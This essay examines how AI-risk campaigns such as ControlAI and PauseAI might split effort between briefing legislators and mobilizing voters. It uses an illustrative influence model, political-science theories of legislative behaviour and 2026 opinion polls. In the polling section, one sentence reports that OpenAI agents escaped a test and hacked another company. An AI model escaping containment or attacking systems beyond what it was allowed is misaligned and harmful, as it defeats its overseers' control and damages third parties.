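# Persuading Policymakers or the Public about AI Risk: Reach, Receptiveness and Influence on Policy

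## Two audiences for AI risk campaigns

Several advocacy groups campaign for governments to restrain the development of advanced artificial intelligence. They warn mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI systems more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They say humanity could lose control of its future or die out if companies build such systems before anyone knows how to control them. Their demands vary widely. The mildest are for rules that make AI companies disclose safety information or that protect employees who report dangers. The nonprofit ControlAI asks for a licensing system, a ban on deliberately building superintelligence, and a requirement that companies prove, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities such as hacking. The volunteer movement PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to work on the most advanced ("frontier") systems until developers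 can proceed safely and under democratic control. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has its rules in place.

A campaign that wants governments to act on AI risk, and has a limited budget, has to choose how much to focus on policymakers and how much on the public. The British House of Commons has 650 members and the US Congress has 535 voting members, so a small staff can hope to meet many of them. The public numbers tens of millions in Britain and hundreds of millions in the US, almost all of whom can change the law only by influencing someone with the power to do so.

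### What a campaign can change

Which audience a campaign should choose depends on reach, receptiveness and influence on policy. *Reach* is the number of people in an audience who receive the campaign's message, for a given budget. *Receptiveness* is the share of those people who then move toward the campaign's position. For example, a restaurant owner who delivers 10,000 menus and gains 20 customers has much greater reach than one who tells ten friends about her restaurant, but the friends are more receptive if six of them come to dinner.

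*Downstream influence* is the change in policy that follows from one person's change of mind or action. Campaigners can easily mistake receptiveness for it, because a warm reception feels like progress. For example, a parent who wants a crossing outside the school may persuade every neighbor at once but need three meetings to convince the council's road engineer, who is the only one who can get the crossing painted.

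A campaign can *persuade* people, changing what they believe or which policy they support. It can also *mobilize* people who already agree, getting them to take actions such as writing to a legislator, donating, or voting on the issue. For example, many people who have never given blood already approve of blood donation. A leaflet on its benefits will do little for them, but a donation van outside their office might get them to give blood.

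*Salience is* how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, whichever side they take. A man can favor longer library hours for twenty years without ever basing a vote on them. If the council then closes his branch, the issue may start to affect his vote even though his opinion hasn't changed. Even high salience does not guarantee action. A tenant may care more about her rent than any other political issue and still miss the tenants' meeting because nobody told her about it, which is a failure of mobilization.

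### Lobbying, delegates and trustees

*Inside lobbying* is direct contact with officials, such as briefings and meetings. *Outside lobbying* puts pressure on officials through the public, with petitions, letters, protests and advertising. A voter's letter to her member of parliament counts as outside lobbying, even though it goes directly to an official, because its influence comes from her vote rather than her expertise.

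How much either kind of campaign can achieve depends partly on how legislators understand their job. A *delegate* votes as constituents wish, while a *trustee* votes on personal judgment and answers for it at the next election. Edmund Burke gave the classic defense of the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. If all legislators were pure delegates, briefing them would be almost pointless, and a campaign should put all its effort into persuading their voters. A petition would do little more than suggest something for pure trustees to consider.

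The same legislator may follow her district's views on a hospital closure and her own judgment on shipping insurance, about which her district has no view. AI risk could plausibly resemble either issue, and much of the disagreement among campaigners is about which one it resembles.

### Briefing lawmakers directly

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then informing every relevant person in the democratic process and convincing them to take a stance. These people include civil servants, journalists and civil society groups, though ControlAI began with British lawmakers.

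Gabriel Alfour (2026), who originated the plan, explains his reasoning in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. He says most lawmakers and laypeople have never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk, so he sees the main problem as reach rather than receptiveness. In his account, policy organizations have acted as if the main difficulty were persuading people, and so have worried about respectability and the Overton window (the range of ideas a politician can voice without seeming extreme). ControlAI (2026) reports that about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, though how much that matters depends on what supporting the campaign commits a lawmaker to.

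ControlAI does not regard openly briefing policymakers as elite politics. Its *Designing the DIP* criticizes the less public strategy of placing trusted people in influential posts at AI companies and in government, which it attributes above all to the funder Open Philanthropy. ControlAI argues that allied groups end up competing for these few posts, and that the secrecy keeps newcomers out and citizens uninformed. Open briefing, it says, can use more money and more people because there is always another ministry or another country's parliament to visit.

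*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* is a post on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. It also leans toward persuading policymakers and experts, with some hesitation, but for different reasons. One is that if voters split into pro-safety and anti-safety camps, the party on the anti-safety side becomes hard to work with and the argument gets cruder. Another is that people mostly attend to what affects their daily lives, so if AI causes no severe harm until it causes a catastrophic one, the public would start to care too late. The third is that lobbying officials is quicker than changing the opinions of a whole country, which matters a lot if superintelligence is only a few years away.

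In support, the post points out that governments already deal with some remote risks, such as asteroid impacts and biological weapons, without popular demand. Officials have their own motives for doing so, including national power and the wish to avoid future controversies, so a trustee can act early without waiting for the voters.

The comparison is generous, because no large industry profits from asteroids. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI accept that governments reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them, but think the incentives to press on with AI are too strong for that to happen again. The LessWrong post concedes that climate activism became a successful popular movement about a mostly future risk, and that AI may already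 be a partisan topic whatever campaigners do.

### Building a public movement

PauseAI began in 2023 as an online volunteer network. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organization. In its fundraising appeal, *Donate to help pause AI*, PauseAI US emphasizes "public pressure that shifts the conversation entirely" over technical argument, though it also lobbies lawmakers.

Elmore has had to defend this mainly against people who share her fears. Many of them belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore complains that they treat anything less than a full international pause as a failure of her strategy. She thinks the strategy "works at all doses", because weaker safety measures also become easier to pass when more people favor a pause.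 If she is right, the low odds of a pause are not enough reason to dismiss the pause movement.

PauseAI's British chapter makes a narrower claim. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), it says that convincing more of the public is not its comparative advantage at the moment. Other groups do mass communication, and AI progress itself will frighten people. The chapter's job is to turn whatever concern exists into organized pressure, which is a bet on mobilization over persuasion. It sketches two ways this could pay off:

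- **A special interest group.** Some 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 in each constituency, press their members of parliament whenever AI comes up. The model is the US sugar lobby, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks.
- **A mass movement.** Protests keep doubling in size until a serious but survivable AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster, and the prime minister has to open treaty negotiations.

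The sugar lobby is an awkward model for a movement that speaks for the public, because it gets its way without majority support, through a few people who care intensely about the issue. The second scenario needs broad support and lucky timing. One reader of the post roughly estimated a 50% chance that the growth trend holds, a 10% chance that a large enough warning event occurs, and a 10% chance that the government then acts, for a combined chance of 0.5%. The reader made clear that these were guesses, but they show how much the scenario depends on events outside the campaign's control.

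Supporters of a movement also disagree about whom to invite. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference," not that superintelligence is bad. He would recruit parents worried about their children and neighbors of planned data centers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued in the same article that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the organized constituencies that take part will shape the result. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly argues for going to unions, churches and town halls. Da Rui and Fournes, however, want a movement that concentrates on catastrophic risk. They keep their distance from general anti-AI sentiment, some of which they find inflammatory.

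### The case against a mass movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argued that building such a movement would probably do more harm than good. In his view, five thousand callers matter to a senator as a sign that many more people share their concern, rather than for their own votes. If opponents can show that a funder recruited the callers (a form of manufactured support known as astroturf), the calls lose that value, and officials may start to discount spontaneous calls as well. Leicht attributes the Senate's 2025 rejection of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws to opposition that nobody could plausibly call manufactured.

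He also fears for the experts, because few people know the field of AI safety well and its most visible protesters will define it for everyone else. He reads research on environmental protest as showing that a radical flank can help moderates as long as the public can tell the two apart, and he thinks shared funders make that hard in AI safety. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab was less pessimistic when she spoke to Alys Key for Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025). She said Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular but made home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then made progress. She also said that violence can taint a whole movement.

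Leicht's remaining worry is that a movement is hard to steer. Useful AI policy changes as the technology does, but a movement cannot easily change its demands without its supporters feeling betrayed. If campaigners had built a movement around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, its central demand would already have been unworkable when he wrote. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because anyone could count road deaths. Reductions in extinction risk have no comparable measure, so an AI movement may drift toward jobs, the environment or plain dislike of technology companies.

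PauseAI addresses some of these problems. Da Rui and Fournes agree that a movement needs one clear demand, and "pause" is loose enough not to go out of date when the technology changes. PauseAI also binds national chapters to a common charter and can withdraw their right to use the name. But a loose demand has a drawback that Leicht had already pointed out. When what a crowd wants is only weakly linked to the bill under discussion, a politician can more easily satisfy the crowd with a popular law that does nothing for safety.

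Leicht thinks public opinion already helps the cause, and that organizers are more likely to spoil that help than add to it. He would instead build narrow groups, each with a credible constituency, such as artists on copyright or the youth organization Encode on child sexual abuse material.

### Public pressure behind private briefings

Da Rui and Fournes tell a story about a member of the European Parliament who receives an excellent briefing from a ControlAI expert. She believes it but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and start a fight with a growing industry, and no constituent has ever written to her about the subject. If she had been hearing for six months beforehand from voters who would remember the issue at an election, it would be politically feasible for her to act on the same briefing.

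She fits neither of Burke's types very well. She already agrees with the campaign, and her constituents have expressed no wish for her to follow. She is held back by the risk of going first. If many legislators are in her position, briefings and public pressure are more effective together, and a campaign that spent everything on one of them would waste much of its money.

Da Rui and Fournes propose a division of labor, adapted from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which policy groups such as ControlAI brief officials and draft laws while PauseAI organizes voters. On this view, clumsy letters from voters are not a serious problem, because the policy groups make the argument and the letters only have to show that many people care enough to write.

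In practice the groups already overlap. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes every volunteer as a potential amateur lobbyist, and ControlAI helps citizens send messages to their representatives. The evidence behind the story is slight, though. Da Rui and Fournes cite one real case, in which Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position at a Brussels conference in February 2026 and asked for more public support. A politician might say the same thing to decline politely.

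### Where the positions turn on facts

Values explain some of this disagreement, ControlAI's insistence on openness being one example. Most of it rests on claims that somebody could check:

1. When lawmakers and ordinary voters first hear the case for extinction risk, what share of each moves toward it, and does the change last?
2. How salient is the concern that people already have? If it is common but weak, Sherman and PauseAI UK are right that persuasion is not what is missing, but a campaign must then find out whether it can raise salience or only harvest what events produce.
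3. When constituents change their minds, do legislators follow, and do they do so on a technical subject that few people vote on?
4. Do officials discount messages that an organization has prompted, as Leicht expects, or does sheer volume still count with them?
5. Does a lawmaker who signs a campaign's statement go on to do anything costly, such as sponsoring a bill or voting against the party?
6. Does campaigning in public push AI risk into party politics faster than it would have gone there anyway?

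## A model of influence per person persuaded

To divide its budget, a campaign needs to know what one more pound achieves with each audience. A forum post, *Which audience is most neglected in AI safety communications*, tentatively rates the public as the most neglected audience. Its author thinks the public is easy to inform but is unsure whether informing it changes anything, and sees policymakers as a direct route to policy for people who have access to them. The post's "tractability" rating covers both how readily an audience accepts a message and what happens afterward. A formula can keep those steps apart:

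> influence per pound = people reached per pound × share persuaded × share who act × policy effect of each action

The number of people reached per pound measures reach, and the share persuaded measures receptiveness. The share who act, multiplied by the policy effect of each action, gives downstream influence. Here is an example in which every input is illustrative:

| Illustrative input | Briefing legislators | Advertising to the public |
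|---|---|---|
| People reached per pound | 0.001 (£1,000 per briefing) | 50 (2p per person) |
| Share persuaded | 50% | 1% |
| Share of those who act | 20% | 1% |
| Cost of one action | £10,000 | £200 |

Legislators are expensive to reach, and there are few of them. At £1,000 each, a campaign could brief all 650 members of the House of Commons for £650,000, and any further spending would only pay for repeat meetings. Advertising can reach members of the public for pennies each, and a campaign is unlikely to run out of people, but someone who scrolls past an advertisement receives much less information than a legislator who sits through a meeting.

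The 50% persuasion rate is close to what ControlAI reports for its own briefings. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who decline, so the rate may fall as a campaign reaches the rest.

Acting also means something different for each audience. A legislator might propose an amendment or vote against their party. A member of the public might write a letter, donate, or change their vote. Signing a statement is so easy that it is better evidence of persuasion than of action.

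With these inputs, spending £10,000 produces either one legislator's amendment or 50 letters from voters. Advertising is the better choice only if 50 letters change policy more than one amendment does. Errors in the four inputs multiply, so if each could be wrong by a factor of three, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 81.

### The district's opinion and the legislator's own

The policy effect of a letter is the hardest input to guess, because it depends on how much legislators care what their voters think. Suppose a legislator's position on an AI bill runs from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favor), and that it follows a simple rule:

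> position = λ × district opinion + (1 − λ) × own belief

Here λ (lambda) is the weight the legislator gives to district opinion, which is the average view of the district's electors on the same scale. Burke's trustee has a λ of 0, and a pure delegate has a λ of 1.

In an illustrative district of 75,000 electors, about the size of a British constituency, the legislator has a λ of 0.5. If a briefing moves her own belief by 0.5, her position moves by 0.25. Persuading one elector to switch from firm opposition to firm support moves the district average by 1/75,000 and her position by half that. The campaign would have to persuade 37,500 electors to make that switch to match the effect of the briefing.

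If λ is 0.9, the briefing moves her position by only 0.05, and about 4,200 converted electors have the same effect.

This assumes she knows what her district thinks, and Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter doubt that most legislators do. The blog post *Is it accurate to say, "Politicians Don't Actually Care What Voters Want"?* (2020) quotes their working paper, which cites surveys showing that US legislators and their staff systematically misjudge constituents' opinions on prominent policies. Suppose our legislator instead judges opinion only from the 500 people who write to her. Each writer then counts 150 times as much as an elector did before, and the briefing has the same effect as 250 letters taking the campaign's side instead of the other.

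| λ (illustrative) | Converted electors equal to one briefing | Converted letter writers equal to one briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 112,500 (more than the district has) | 750 (more than the number who write) |
| 0.5 | 37,500 | 250 |
| 0.9 | about 4,200 | about 28 |

The most similar published model suggests a low λ. Levitt (1996), in *How Do Senators Vote?*, estimated that US senators give their voters' preferences a quarter of the weight when they vote. Their own ideology matters most, and the national party line has some influence. If the remaining three quarters all went to personal belief, persuading everyone in a district would affect its legislator's vote less than a single briefing that persuaded the legislator.

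But ideology here means a politician's general outlook, and one meeting is unlikely to shift that by half the scale. A briefing on AI risk can move a legislator's belief that far only if she has not yet formed a view or the subject doesn't touch her ideology.

Costs also favor the briefing. In the advertising example, the campaign pays £2 for each person it persuades, so persuading 37,500 electors would cost £75,000. Even at a λ of 0.9, the campaign would cost about £8,300, compared with £1,000 for the briefing. The campaign is cheaper only when λ exceeds roughly 0.99.

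### Why salience should raise λ

A legislator who ignores her district risks losing only the votes of people who notice and care. Suppose she won her seat by 5,000 votes. She can safely follow her own judgment on AI if 200 voters would switch their vote over it, but she has to take their view seriously if 8,000 would. So λ for the same person should vary by issue and rise with salience.

In *Congress* (1974), Mayhew describes legislators' experience in much this way. Most individual votes attract little notice at home. Occasionally, though, the Senate holds a showdown vote. The president gets involved, the press reports where each senator stands, and opponents bring the vote up again at the next election. His examples include the 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty and the civil rights votes of 1964 and 1965.

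A campaign that raises salience can therefore change a legislator's position without changing anyone's opinion. If her district stands at 0.7 and her own belief at 0.2, her position is 0.45 with a λ of 0.5 and 0.65 with a λ of 0.9. The gain depends on the gap between her and her voters, so publicity is most useful with legislators who are less worried than the people they represent. If a briefing had already raised her own belief to 0.9, the same rise in λ would lower her position from 0.80 to 0.72.

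### Parties, gatekeepers and elections

The rule has no term for party whips, the legislators who enforce the party line. Canen and Kendall built a voting model that separates what members of Congress want from what their leaders make them do. They attribute about 65% of the gap between the parties in 2018 roll-call votes to party discipline. Where whips are strong, a backbencher's position may matter less than the minister's or party leader's, and briefing the person who sets the line may be worth dozens of ordinary briefings.

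Power is also uneven within a party. A committee chair can keep a bill off the agenda, and a bill usually has to get past several such gatekeepers. If each of five gatekeepers has an illustrative 80% chance of letting it through, it has a 33% chance of becoming law. Making one of them certain to let it through raises that only to 41%. A campaign that counts supportive legislators can miss the effect of these gatekeepers.

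People who are persuaded may also persuade others. If a briefing convinces one legislator and she convinces three colleagues, the briefing should count as persuading four. Voters talk to each other too, but a legislator's colleagues can all vote on legislation.

The rule also turns every small change of opinion into a small change of position, but sponsoring a bill is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a legislator will sponsor a bill only if her position reaches 0.7. After a briefing, her own belief is 0.9, but she thinks her district stands at 0.2, so her position is 0.55 and she does nothing. Letters then raise her estimate of the district to 0.6, which brings her position to 0.75, and she sponsors the bill. Without the briefing, her own belief would have been 0.4, and the same letters would have brought her position only to 0.5. The European legislator in da Rui and Fournes's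 story likewise needed both the briefing and the letters.

Finally, legislators leave office. Matsusaka (2025) distinguishes two accounts of how elections produce representation. In *accountability* theories, sitting legislators adjust to voters because voters can reward or punish them. In *selection* theories, voters choose someone who already shares their preferences and expect that person to act on those preferences in office. The λ rule covers only accountability. If selection matters more, public opinion changes policy slowly, as voters replace legislators with others who hold different beliefs, and λ could be close to zero even in a district that gets exactly what it wants. A briefing can also lose its value when the legislator who received it is voted out, whereas the voters a campaign has persuaded can still help choose the successor. A campaign with a long time horizon therefore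 has more reason to focus on the public than one that expects superintelligence within a few years.

### The case for mobilization

Persuading voters looked expensive partly because so few of those who saw the advertisement changed their minds, and so few of those then wrote. Many people may already be worried, however. The number of active supporters in a district is:

> active supporters = population × share concerned × share of those who act

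Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the 75,000 electors are concerned about AI risk and 1% of those act on it. The district then has 52,500 concerned people, 525 of them active. If a campaign persuaded everybody else and 1% of them also acted, the number of active people would rise to 750, an increase of 43%. If it left opinion unchanged but got 3% of concerned people to act, the number would triple to 1,575, and it could grow much further because 97% of concerned people would still be inactive.

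Letters also cost less when much of the public is already concerned. An advertisement that has to persuade people first costs £200 for each letter it produces. If 70% of the public is already concerned, and 1% of concerned viewers write a letter after seeing the advertisement, each letter costs about £3.

At that price letters can compete with briefings. Return to the legislator who judges her district by her mail, and suppose all 500 of her letters have been hostile. Another 500 friendly ones would raise her estimate of the district by 0.5, as much as the briefing raised her own belief. With a λ of 0.5 the two have equal effects, and the letters cost about £1,400 against £1,000 for the briefing. With a λ of 0.9, about 30 letters would match the briefing, for less than £100. (To get 500 letters, though, the campaign would have to reach almost every elector in the district.)

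Room to grow justifies spending money only if growth is cheap. In this district, a 10% rise in the share of people who are concerned adds about 53 active supporters, and so does a 10% rise in the share of concerned people who act. But raising concern from 70% to 77% means persuading 5,250 people, while raising action from 1% to 1.1% means prompting 53. Mobilization is therefore cheaper unless getting one person to act costs more than persuading 100. It could cost that much, because the 1% who already write are presumably the keenest, and an organizer might have to spend several evenings with each new recruit.

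Mobilization also doesn't influence a legislator who already knows from good polls that 70% of her district is concerned, unless she learns from the letters how much those people care. Opponents can mobilize too, and an AI company with offices in the district may be able to influence her with a single phone call.

The most serious doubt is whether people who express concern about AI in a poll are really concerned. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) reconsidered his influential theory that people mostly take their opinions from political leaders. He accepted Gabriel Lenz's evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when choosing whom to support. Concern about AI expressed in a poll could be just as weak.

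Suppose only 10% of electors are seriously concerned. The same 525 active people are then 7% of those 7,500 people. The number of concerned people could grow at most tenfold, and the share of them who act at most about fourteenfold, so mobilization loses most of its advantage. The campaign would still have to make people care, which is much closer to persuasion than to sending reminders.

Zaller also gives a reason to think that persuading a small number of people can matter. Drawing on the political scientist Philip Converse, he describes *issue publics*, mostly separate groups that each hold strong opinions on a narrow subject. A campaign may only need to build one of these groups, as PauseAI UK hopes to do with 20 volunteers per constituency.

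### What re-election rewards

Political scientists have several theories of what moves legislators, and each suggests a different way to spend additional money. Mayhew assumes that members of Congress care only about re-election, though he admits this is too strong. On this view, a legislator's own beliefs don't affect what she does, and a briefing is useful only for what it tells her about voters.

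He argues that members pursue re-election in three ways. They advertise themselves with newsletters and condolence letters. They claim credit for benefits such as a dam in the district. And they take positions, which means saying things that voters like to hear. Voters reward them for the statement itself, whether or not anything comes of it.

Politicians find it hard to claim credit for large achievements. Mayhew points out that almost nobody would believe a congressman who said he had curbed inflation by himself. Claiming credit for preventing a catastrophe would be even harder. His theory therefore predicts that members of Congress will sign plenty of statements about AI risk but do little hard work on bills.

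Even signing a petition can hurt a legislator politically. He cites a finding that House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater, their party's badly beaten 1964 presidential candidate, lost more ground that year than colleagues who had not signed. A legislator who signs a warning about superintelligence has to guess whether it will look farsighted or eccentric.

Mayhew's exceptions suggest that a campaign should spend its next pound on organizing an attentive group and on offering the issue to politicians at risk of losing their seats. Small audiences that watch closely can get legislators to do real work. In the 1960s the postal unions followed the committees that set their pay, and supplied money and volunteers to members who helped them. An AI campaign could do the same with a few hundred organized supporters. Mayhew also notes that members in electoral danger sometimes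 gamble on a new issue, as Senator Warren Magnuson did when he took up consumer protection after a narrow win in 1962.

Mayhew's theory is weakest on parties. In *David Mayhew on political parties (1974 edition)*, Nyhan quotes his claim that no theory of Congress built around parties would get very far, as a sign of how much politics has changed since.

### People who do not care yet

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold also assumes that legislators want to be re-elected, but he argues that they consider inattentive citizens as well as attentive ones. They weigh the existing preferences of attentive citizens together with the *potential preferences* of inattentive ones, which are the opinions those citizens would form if someone gave them a reason to. A member voting on an obscure bill therefore has to consider how the vote would look in an opponent's advertisement.

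According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of student notes on the book, a potential preference is likely to become a real one when the effect on people is large, comes soon after the decision and falls on people who live close together, and when an *instigator* complains about it loudly. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader is the standard example of an instigator.

An AI catastrophe would be large, but there would be little to notice before it happened, and its victims would not be concentrated in one district. A campaign can do little about these facts, but it can supply the instigator. It can also make the link between a vote and its effects easy to trace, for example by demanding a recorded vote on a single question. Leaders who want to protect members from blame do the opposite, putting an unpopular measure in a large bill. Arnold's theory supports spending on publicity about named votes and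 on spokespeople who will still be available when something goes wrong.

Zaller notes that President John F. Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to the communists. Polls at the time did not show such strong feeling, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may have been right. Someone briefing a legislator might use the same fear by asking what her voters would say after an AI disaster that she had voted to ignore. The briefing would then change her estimate of opinion in her district as well as her own belief, which the λ rule treats as separate.

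It is less clear whether the fear is justified. Voters rarely know how their representatives vote, and Clinton and Tessin (2008) found little evidence that interest groups or the press make up for this by sounding a "fire alarm" when a member strays. Legislators may fear exposure anyway, since a single lost seat is enough to frighten the rest, but a campaign cannot rely on others to alert voters unprompted.

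### Helping legislators who already agree

Lobbyists often spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them and little with the undecided, which makes little sense if their job is persuasion. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain this by treating lobbying as a kind of grant. Legislators care about many issues and lack the time and staff to work on most of them. A lobbyist specializes in one issue and can offer research, draft speeches and news of what other members are planning. This help lets a sympathetic legislator get more done on that issue without changing her mind.

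If a lobbyist gives a legislator a finished speech that she was going to write anyway, she can spend the time saved on another issue, such as farm prices. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a simple grant. In a *matching* grant, the recipient has to contribute her own resources. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, and the legislator tells an assistant to drop his other work and develop it with the lobbyist. A campaign about AI risk would do better to offer help that legislators can use only by working on AI.

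The theory implies that a campaign should spend its next pound on helping the legislators who care most about the issue, and among those, the ones who can get the most done, such as committee leaders. The campaign doesn't need votes or money to offer, because allies welcome research. Hall and Deardorff think direct persuasion is worthwhile only if the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote will probably settle the matter, and the result is in doubt. They believe those conditions seldom coincide.

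The theory fits AI risk awkwardly because a new issue has few allies to subsidize. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. That is a personal guess, but if it is roughly right, many legislators have weak preferences because nobody has raised the issue with them. Early briefings would then be a worthwhile way to find allies, including people who would have agreed with anyone who explained the problem. After that, the campaign should stop counting converts and help the best-placed ones write amendments. A high conversion rate would be a reason to start that work sooner.

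Hall and Deardorff also suggest that public pressure has effects that voting records don't show. They imagine parents who learn that dirty air harms children with asthma and start to press their representative. A representative who already favors clean air works harder for it. One who opposes it probably still votes against it but puts less effort into fighting it, and one who is wavering may change sides. Only that last change would appear in a roll call, so a study of votes alone would miss much of what the parents achieved.

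### Letters as evidence

Kollman (1998), in *Outside Lobbying*, interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers to find out why groups appeal to the public. Earlier scholars had mostly attributed these appeals to the groups' own needs, such as recruiting members. Kollman gives more weight to the groups' need to demonstrate their public support to politicians.

The theory rests on a distinction between popularity and salience. McKissick's review of *Outside Lobbying* explains that politicians usually have a fair idea of what people think about an issue but are much less sure how much they care. Salience also changes quickly, and it helps politicians judge whether people will act on their opinion at an election. A flood of letters is useful evidence of salience. Under the λ rule, the letters raise λ without changing district opinion.

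Letters are evidence of public concern only if they are hard to produce without it, which is why astroturf worries Leicht. On Kollman's theory, the next pound is therefore better spent on actions that take supporters some effort, such as visiting a local office, than on one-click form emails.

Outside lobbying also favors groups that already have the public on their side, because drawing attention to an unpopular position would backfire. In an earlier study of more than 60 interest groups, Kollman found that those that generally agreed with public opinion did more outside lobbying. If most people are worried about AI, outside lobbying suits the campaign better than it suits the companies. Kollman's formal model takes an issue's salience as given, but McKissick notes that Kollman himself thinks this unrealistic, since lobbying may well change how much people care about the issue.

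The choice between inside and outside lobbying may also depend on how much change a campaign wants. Wolton's *Lobbying, Inside and Out* models a politician who chooses how far a reform should go while one group pushes for change and another defends existing policy. In the model, heavy inside lobbying goes with compromise and reflects the strength of the defenders, while outside lobbying goes with comprehensive reform and reflects the strength of the group that wants change. A ban on superintelligence would be a very comprehensive reform, so a campaign for one would probably need public support at some stage, whereas a modest disclosure rule might pass without it.

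If letters work as evidence of what voters care about, each additional letter should also have less influence. The first hundred may convince a legislator that her voters care about AI at all, but the next thousand would then add little, and the campaign would do better to spend its next pound in a district whose legislator has received none.

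## Surveys of concern about AI among voters and officials

Mobilizing voters looks far more worthwhile if 70% of them are seriously worried about AI than if only 10% are. A campaigner can find American polls from 2026 to support either number. The results depend largely on whether the pollster asked about AI in general, rules for AI, extinction, or how people will vote.

### Unease about AI in general

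The Associated Press and the research center NORC polled American adults in late September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, reports that the poll surveyed 2,140 people and that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast."

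Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same figure, 63%, in February. The two polls can't show whether views changed over the summer, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents said they were not sure, while hardly any did in AP-NORC's. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%, and the share would then have fallen between the polls instead of barely changing.

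Surveys that repeat the same question are a better guide to change, and they suggest that concern is rising slowly. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 63% of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI became more negative this year after growing more positive for two years, and that young adults' views shifted most.

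Two Ipsos polls show that some of this opinion is weakly held. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online in the four days to September 20. They found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or gave no answer. When Ipsos asked a similar question in October for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

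The second poll, taken a few weeks after the first, got nearly everyone to pick a side. The share of favorable answers was 31 points higher than in the first poll, and the share of unfavorable answers was 18 points higher. Half the country did not make up its mind in those few weeks. The polls also differed in wording, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a campaign should not count people without an opinion as future supporters.

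Polls differ on which age group is most worried. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which polls on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 56% were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited than concerned. Concern rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those over 64. In the ABC poll, by contrast, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC and Fox News also found more worry or caution among younger people.

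AIPI used opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, and young volunteers may differ from other young people. YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions for AIPI in 2023, but it also relies on volunteers. Fox News instead drew its sample from the national voter file. AIPI's age figures are probably not a reliable basis for deciding whether a movement should recruit students or pensioners.

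### Support for rules, and for a ban

AIPI asked the voters it surveyed to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. A ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, also beat no regulation, by 63% to 17%. But voters preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

Either 63% or 21% of voters support a ban, depending on the alternative. Some voters may prefer a ban to having no safeguards, but still like safeguards without a ban best.

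Future of Life Institute (2025), a survey by a group that campaigns for restraint in AI development, got a result close to the higher figure. Just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both positions.

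The 21% is the more discouraging figure for PauseAI, because a legislator considering a pause will usually have a milder bill to vote for instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that very few respondents in a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on September 16–18 wanted to stop AI completely, and that respondents generally preferred to slow it down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

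AIPI has also found much higher support for some measures. About 86% of the voters it surveyed agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. And 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which sounds close to PauseAI's position. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements that mentioned no downside or rival policy. The off-switch statement did not specify how the switch would work or who would control it.

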